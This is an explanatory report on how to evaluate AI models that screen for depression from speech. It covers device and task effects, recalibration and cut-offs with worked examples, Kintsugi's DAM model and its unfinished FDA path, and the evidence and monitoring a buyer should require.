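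Recording on a phone can make a healthy voice appear unhealthy. *Assessment of Two Audio-Recording Methods for Remote Collection of Vocal Biomarkers* (2022), a study of smokers' voices, found higher shimmer and a lower harmonics-to-noise ratio in recordings made on a phone than in those made on an audio recorder. *Smartphone Application for the Analysis of Prosodic Features in Running Speech* (2015) found no significant difference in pitch or jitter between a phone and a high-quality microphone, but tested only two people.

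File formats add further differences. A recording sampled 16,000 times a second, as in DAIC-WOZ, contains nothing above 8,000 Hz. Compressed formats such as MP3 and AAC discard detail that listeners would barely notice, which may include some of the tiny variations that jitter and shimmer measure. Brenes (2025), in *Data Collection for Automatic Depression Identification in Spanish Speakers*, knew of no study of how audio quality affects deep-learning models of depression. The format conversion by Wiley and colleagues hardly changed DAM's results, but this finding covers only one model.

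Noise removal can introduce errors. Software that silences quiet stretches may also cut breaths and soft word endings, making the measured pauses longer. Automatic volume control evens out differences in loudness that a model may rely on. Phones and video-call programs often apply both without telling the user. But cleaning can also remove a shortcut, as it did in the Alzheimer's recordings where models could predict the diagnosis from silence alone. The evaluator should therefore test the model on both the raw and the cleaned audio.

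### A crossed test

A study can separate the effects of task and equipment by recording the same people doing two tasks, each on two devices. Each person might answer an open question and read a passage, in random order, while a studio microphone and a phone record at the same time. Everyone also fills in the same questionnaire. A frozen model then rates all four recordings of each person.

Suppose the developers trained the model on spontaneous answers recorded with a studio microphone. These invented AUCs show the pattern each cause would produce.

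| Cause of failure | Answer, studio | Answer, phone | Reading, studio | Reading, phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Device | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Task | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Device and task, each adding to the loss | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Only the combination | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Something else, such as the people, language or questionnaire | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

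In the last row, the model fails even under the conditions it was trained for. Changing the microphone or the task would not help there, and the evaluator would need a comparison group from the original population.

The AUC misses a device that raises everyone's score equally, so the evaluator should also compare the scores themselves. Let AS and AP be a person's scores for the answer on the studio microphone and the phone, and RS and RP the scores for the reading:

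device effect = ½ × [(AP − AS) + (RP − RS)]

task effect = ½ × [(RS − AS) + (RP − AP)]

interaction = (RP − RS) − (AP − AS)

If the average scores are AS = 40, AP = 55, RS = 42 and RP = 57, the device effect is 15 points, the task effect is 2 and the interaction is 0. Because the phone adds the same amount in both tasks, a separate cut-off for phones might be enough. To check, the evaluator should calculate the device effect separately for cases and non-cases. If it is 15 points in both groups, the phone may not have changed the ranking. If it is 5 points for cases and 25 for non-cases, the groups' average scores move 20 points closer together, and a new cut-off will not restore that separation.

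The position of the devices also matters. *Influence of Smartphones and Software on Acoustic Voice Measures* (2016) describes a setup with a head-mounted microphone and three phones, all 4 centimeters from the speaker's mouth. This isolates the effect of the device, but patients do not hold a phone that close. Adding a phone at arm's length would show how much the distance and the room affect the measures.

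One suitable corpus is D3TEC (Brenes), in which 62 Spanish speakers in Mexico answered open questions, read texts aloud and described pictures. A studio microphone and an iPhone simultaneously recorded each of the 27 tasks, and each person filled in the PHQ-9. Even if half of the participants were cases, the 95% margin of error around an AUC of 0.70 would be about ±0.13, so only large drops in AUC would be clear. Shifts in the average automated score would be easier to detect, because each person's scores can be compared across tasks and microphones.

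Language is harder to vary in this way, because the same people would have to speak both languages well. Bilingual speakers could do both tasks in each language, but they may express emotion differently in their second language. The evaluator should therefore recruit some people who learned each language first and check whether accuracy drops in one particular language or in whichever language the speaker knows less well.

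## Setting a cut-off and using the score in a health service

If recording by phone raises everyone's score by the same amount, the AUC does not change, but a cut-off chosen on studio recordings will flag too many people. A health service acts on the cut-off, so a model can rank its patients well and still misclassify most of them.

### A good ranking with the wrong cut-off

Suppose a model estimates each person's probability of depression. Its developers tested it on equal numbers of people with and without depression. Its AUC was 0.80, and at a cut-off of 0.50 its sensitivity and specificity were both 72%. A clinic then uses it on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are depressed, but the clinic's phones alter the audio in a way that raises everyone's estimated probability.

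Such shifts are easiest to describe in log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which are 0 for a probability of 0.50 and −2.2 for 0.10. If the phones add 2 to everyone's log-odds, a person who would have scored 0.30 scores 0.76. Assuming the log-odds follow a bell curve among both cases and non-cases, the model now flags 99 of the 100 cases, but also 775 of the 900 non-cases. It misclassifies 776 of the 1,000 patients, but its AUC is still 0.80.

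Recalibration corrects the probabilities without changing the model itself:

corrected log-odds = intercept + slope × original log-odds

To find the slope and intercept, the evaluator runs the model on local patients who have also completed the outcome instrument, then fits a logistic regression that predicts their labels from the model's log-odds alone. In this clinic, with enough data, the slope would be 1 and the intercept −4.2. The intercept combines −2.0 to correct for the effect of the phones and −2.2 to adjust for a prevalence of 10% instead of 50%.

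The slope corrects predictions that are too extreme or too similar. An overfitted model's predictions are usually too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, a prediction of 95% becomes 81%, and one of 5% becomes 19%.

After recalibration, the clinic still has to choose a cut-off. Keeping 0.50 would catch only about 11 of the 100 cases, because few patients have a risk that high. If missing a case is R times as harmful as a false alarm, the clinic should flag people whose risk is above 1 ÷ (1 + R). With R = 9, the cut-off is 10%, and the model flags 72 cases and 248 non-cases. If the staff cannot assess 320 people, they need a higher cut-off and will miss more cases.

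Recalibration with a positive slope keeps everyone in the same order, so it cannot raise the AUC. It would not have made the Chinese text model usable on PDCH, where the AUC was between 0.42 and 0.56. When a model cannot rank people, the estimated slope is close to zero and recalibration assigns everyone roughly the clinic's average risk.

### How much local data recalibration takes

The precision depends mostly on the number of cases. If the evaluator adjusts only the intercept, its 95% margin of error is about:

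1.96 ÷ √(sum of p(1 − p) over the local patients)

Here p is each patient's corrected risk. The table applies this formula, and the corresponding one for the slope, to the invented clinic.

| Local patients | Cases among them | Likely estimates of a true 10% risk, adjusting the intercept only | Likely estimates of a true slope of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 6% to 15% | 0.54 to 1.46 |
| 500 | 50 | 8% to 13% | 0.71 to 1.29 |
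| 1,000 | 100 | 8% to 12% | 0.79 to 1.21 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 9% to 11% | 0.85 to 1.15 |

Two hundred patients are enough to correct a shift as large as the one these phones caused, but not to estimate the slope. With fewer than about 100 cases, it is usually safer to leave the slope at 1 and adjust only the intercept.

The final test needs a separate group of patients because the clinic tunes the intercept, slope and cut-off to its own data. At a prevalence of 10%, Riley and colleagues' minimum of 100 cases for a test would require another 1,000 patients, bringing the total to about 2,000 questionnaires. The clinic could recalibrate on its first 1,000 consecutive patients and test on the next 1,000. Testing on later patients also resembles how the clinic will use the model.

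The sample code in the documentation for Kintsugi's model, *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, also chooses cut-offs on one set of people and checks them on another. But both sets come from Kintsugi's own collection, so a clinic that adopts those cut-offs still has to check them on its own patients.

### Whether far more training data would solve the problem

Kintsugi had much more speech than the public corpora contain. Abramenko and colleagues, who were the company's machine-learning team, report data from 34,457 people from all 50 US states. The participants used their own phones, tablets and laptops to record themselves talking about subjects unrelated to mental health, such as a favorite holiday or actor. The team used 863 hours of recordings to build the model and another 153 hours to test it.

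According to the paper, the training, validation and test groups share no speakers, but the groups add up to 35,143 people, 686 more than the stated total. The recording counts match their stated total, so some people may be in more than one group. These people could make up at most 13% of the test set, too few to explain most of the model's accuracy, but a buyer should ask about them.

The team tried several designs. The table gives their results for depression on the test set.

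| Training | Input when in use | AUC | Sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | Sound | 0.740 | 67.5% |
| Sound only, with a penalty for rating two clips of one person differently | Sound | 0.771 | 69.7% |
| Transcripts only | Words | 0.747 | 68.3% |
| Sound and transcripts | Sound and words | 0.789 | 71.0% |
| Sound, with one part trained to imitate the text model (the released version) | Sound | 0.788 | 71.1% |

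For privacy and consent reasons, Kintsugi did not want to transcribe patients' speech, so it trained a second network to reproduce the text model's transcript embeddings from the audio. DAM's documentation describes the model as using acoustic properties "rather than semantic or lexical information". This is misleading because the model, although it receives no transcript, has learned to recover some of what a transcript contains.

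To find out how much the words matter, Abramenko and colleagues cloned the voices from 590 test recordings and had every clone read the same passage from *Frankenstein*, then one from *1984*. The AUC fell from 0.79 on the original recordings to 0.69 and 0.67. More than half of the model's advantage over guessing therefore remained when every voice spoke the same words.

That remainder may not reflect depression. A cloned voice can still reveal the speaker's age and sex, which may be related to depression in this sample, and the paper does not report how well age and sex alone would perform. Unlike Polle and colleagues, the team also did not clone the speakers saying their own words, so some of the drop may come from imperfect imitation.

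The team got the 71% by choosing the speech-score cut-off that made sensitivity and specificity equal on the test set, once for a PHQ-9 cut-off of 10 and once for 15, and averaging the two results. With 5,353 people, this leaves little room for chance to inflate the figure, but a clinic that sets its speech-score cut-off in advance could get a very different balance of sensitivity and specificity.

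A very large collection of recordings is not enough for reliable transfer. The model that Abramenko and colleagues trained on one had an AUC of only 0.71 on DAIC-WOZ and between 0.51 and 0.65 in pregnancy. They did not test how accuracy changes with the number of speakers, so their results do not show what more recordings of the same kind would add. However, a model cannot learn much about other tasks or patients from more speakers answering the same prompts. Adding different clinics and tasks seems more promising, although the pooling experiments show that this can introduce new shortcuts.

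### What 71% means for a clinic

The share of flagged people who are cases is called the positive predictive value:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The table assumes that both sensitivity and specificity stay at 71%.

| Prevalence | Cases caught per 1,000 people | False alarms | Cases missed | Flagged people who are cases |
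|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36 | 276 | 15 | 11% |
| 10% | 71 | 261 | 29 | 21% |
| 20% | 142 | 232 | 58 | 38% |
| 30% | 213 | 203 | 87 | 51% |
| 50% | 355 | 145 | 145 | 71% |

At a prevalence of 10%, only about one in five people the model flags is a case, compared with about seven in ten at a prevalence of 50%. Among the people it does not flag at 10% prevalence, 96% are non-cases, a small improvement on the 90% in the whole group.

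In these figures, a case is defined by a high questionnaire score, not a diagnosis. Suppose the questionnaire's sensitivity and specificity for major depression are both 88%, the figure given earlier for the PHQ-8, and its errors are unrelated to the model's. The model's sensitivity and specificity for the diagnosis would then both be about 66%, and at 10% prevalence, 18% of the people it flagged would have major depression. If everyone filled in the questionnaire instead, 45% of those flagged would have it. The model can still be useful where patients would not otherwise be screened, as long as someone follows up the people it flags.

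### Two company-run tests

Karlin and colleagues analyzed case management calls from Highmark Health, a large US insurer and healthcare provider. Highmark and Ellipsis Health, which makes the model, both had staff among the authors. Before the blind test on 671 calls, Ellipsis adjusted its model on 1,336 other calls with known PHQ-8 scores. This is a good example of local tuning followed by a separate test. But all the calls came from the same health system and the same pool of 46 case managers, so the result may not hold at another insurer.

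With the usual PHQ-8 cut-off of 10 defining a case, the AUC was 0.81, and sensitivity and specificity were both 72% at the score threshold where they were equal. In this test set, 379 of the 671 members (56%) were cases, so about 77% of the people flagged at that threshold would be cases. Most of the calls were with behavioral health case managers, which helps to explain the high prevalence. In a general practice where 10% of patients are cases, the same sensitivity and specificity would mean that only 22% of the people flagged were cases.

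The severity estimates varied more between subgroups.

| Group in the test set | People | Concordance correlation | Average error, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 39 or younger | 183 | 0.57 | 3.93 |
| Age 40 to 64 | 344 | 0.47 | 4.32 |
| Age 65 or older | 144 | 0.61 | 3.62 |
| Women | 462 | 0.53 | 3.95 |
| Men | 207 | 0.54 | 4.29 |
| Behavioral health calls | 561 | 0.55 | 4.00 |
| Other case management calls | 110 | 0.46 | 4.40 |
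| Least socially vulnerable areas | 150 | 0.61 | 3.83 |
| Most socially vulnerable areas | 51 | 0.44 | 4.57 |

The subgroup figures that Karlin and colleagues report cannot support their conclusion that the model performed consistently across subgroups. Every subgroup has the same AUC (0.81), sensitivity (0.72) and specificity (0.72) as the whole test set. Results for groups as small as 51 people would almost certainly differ by chance, so the overall figures were probably copied into every column.

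The lower accuracy in socially vulnerable areas deserves a follow-up. In the test set, the concordance correlation fell with each step up the four levels of vulnerability. It was also lowest at the highest level of vulnerability in the 1,336 calls used for tuning. However, the most vulnerable group had only 51 people, and Karlin and colleagues recommend about 200 for a stable estimate. They had no data on race or ethnicity.

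The strongest practical argument offered for rating depression from speech is that it would save time, because asking the PHQ-9 questions took nearly 20% of each call. An insurer would have to weigh that saving against an average error of about four points.

Kintsugi's best-known study is Mazur, Costantino and colleagues' *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* (2025), published in the *Annals of Family Medicine*. Three of its five authors are listed as current or former staff in Kintsugi's closure letter. Failory's *4 years in limbo*, a newsletter article and so a weak source, reports a sensitivity of about 71% and a specificity of about 74% for the tool. At a prevalence of 10%, 23% of the people flagged would be cases.

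The study evaluated a predecessor of DAM. The *Mazur Supplemental Materials* (2025) describe that model as a four-layer neural network trained on PHQ-9 scores. The results therefore show how well the model agreed with a questionnaire and do not validate DAM, which has a different design.

### What happened at the FDA

Kintsugi wanted the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorize its software as a medical device. It chose the De Novo pathway, which is for new kinds of lower-risk device with no existing equivalent. Kintsugi's slide deck *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health* lists one meeting with the agency each year from 2022 to 2025. All four were "pre-submissions", in which a company gets advice before it applies.

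For the application, Kintsugi planned to compare its device with clinicians' diagnoses in up to 1,000 English-speaking adults, using a structured diagnostic interview called the SCID-5. This would have been a much better test than another comparison with the PHQ-9. According to a copy of the trial's registration on the website Syfrah (2025), the target was a lower bound of at least 70% for both sensitivity and specificity.

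The main analysis covered only people for whom the device gave a result and, apparently, whose diagnosis the clinicians were confident about. Both restrictions tend to remove borderline cases, which are the hardest to classify. The registration, last updated in April 2025, lists the study as still recruiting and has no results. Abramenko and colleagues do not report any either.

On November 6, 2025, Kintsugi's founder, Grace Chang, spoke in the public hearing at an FDA advisory committee meeting on generative AI devices for mental health. The committee was not reviewing Kintsugi's product. According to the FDA transcript, she argued that even a perfect model would reach only 75% sensitivity and specificity against the SCID-5, because clinicians using that interview agree poorly with each other (a kappa of 0.28).

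The arithmetic is roughly right. If half the people are depressed and two clinicians make independent errors at the same rate, a kappa of 0.28 means each is correct about 76% of the time. But Chang gave no source for the 0.28, and limiting the analysis to confident diagnoses should remove much of the disagreement.

Chang also proposed that the device give no result for 35% of patients, who would fill in a paper questionnaire instead. Suppose the device is 75% accurate for everyone else and 100 of 1,000 patients are depressed. If depressed patients are as likely as others to get no result, the device rates 65 of them and detects 49. Its reported sensitivity would be 75%, but without the paper questionnaires the service would find only 49% of its depressed patients.

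Accounts differ on whether Kintsugi ever applied. Chang told the committee that the study "is being submitted", and her slides describe it as part of the company's De Novo submission, which could mean the company had already applied. However, the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) calls the submission "upcoming". *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA* (Hart, 2026) reports that the company ran out of money while waiting for its final submission. *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, states that Kintsugi never filed, but gives no source.

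The closure letter mentions neither an application nor a refusal. Kintsugi most likely had not applied by November 2025 and closed before it could. Nothing in the FDA or company documents suggests that the agency rejected the model. Neither the closure nor the four advisory meetings are therefore evidence of whether the FDA found the model accurate.

Kintsugi closed in February 2026 and released DAM for anyone to download. Nicholas Cummins, a speech researcher, told Hart that open releases often lack the detailed record of training, validation and safety testing that regulators expect. A company that builds a product on DAM would probably have to produce that evidence itself.

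### The minimum report before purchase

A buyer or regulator should ask for a report on one frozen version of the model that includes:

1. The intended patients, speaking task, language and equipment, and what the service will do when the model flags someone.
2. The outcome instrument, its cut-off, and whether the people who applied it could see the model's score.
3. The source of the test participants, the number of cases and non-cases, every exclusion, and who paid for and ran the test.
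4. The AUC with its confidence interval, beside the results for age and sex alone and for a short questionnaire.
5. The numbers of correct flags, false alarms, missed cases and correct negatives at a cut-off fixed before the test.
6. The number of cases and non-cases that got no result, and the sensitivity when those cases count as missed.
7. The calibration intercept and slope before any local adjustment, the number of people used for the adjustment, and the results afterwards on different people.
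8. The same counts for each severity band and subgroup, including patients with other psychiatric conditions.
9. The expected numbers of correct flags and false alarms at the buyer's own prevalence.

A buyer can't calculate the ninth item without the fifth. Abramenko and colleagues and Karlin and colleagues both report equal-error figures, which are useful for comparing models but don't show how a preset cut-off would perform.

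### Monitoring after launch

The service needs no new labels to monitor the share of patients flagged. At a prevalence of 10%, the 71% model should flag about 66 of every 200 patients, and the number would usually vary by chance between 53 and 79. Repeated results outside that range suggest a change in the patients, the equipment or the software. Staff should also track failed recordings and missing results, and repeat the local test before installing a new version of the model, the speech recognizer or the call system.

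The model can become less accurate even if its flag rate stays stable, so the service also needs a regular sample of patients who complete the outcome instrument around the time of the recording, before they or their clinician see the score. The sample must include patients the model did not flag, because following up only flagged patients reveals false alarms but not missed cases.

Estimating how many cases the score misses requires checking many unflagged patients. In the same example, 4.3% of unflagged people are cases. Checking 200 of them would find about nine cases, so the sensitivity could be from about 60% to 88%. Checking 1,000 would narrow the range to about 66% to 78%.

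The committee's advice at the November meeting was about AI therapy and does not bind the agency, but several of its recommendations also apply to speech-based ratings. It asked for monitoring of changes in performance, a clear way for clinicians and patients to report harm, and safeguards against gradually using a device for untested purposes. For example, a clinic that bought the model to screen new patients might start using it to decide whether treatment is working. The service should agree before launch on who can switch the model off and what results would require them to do so.
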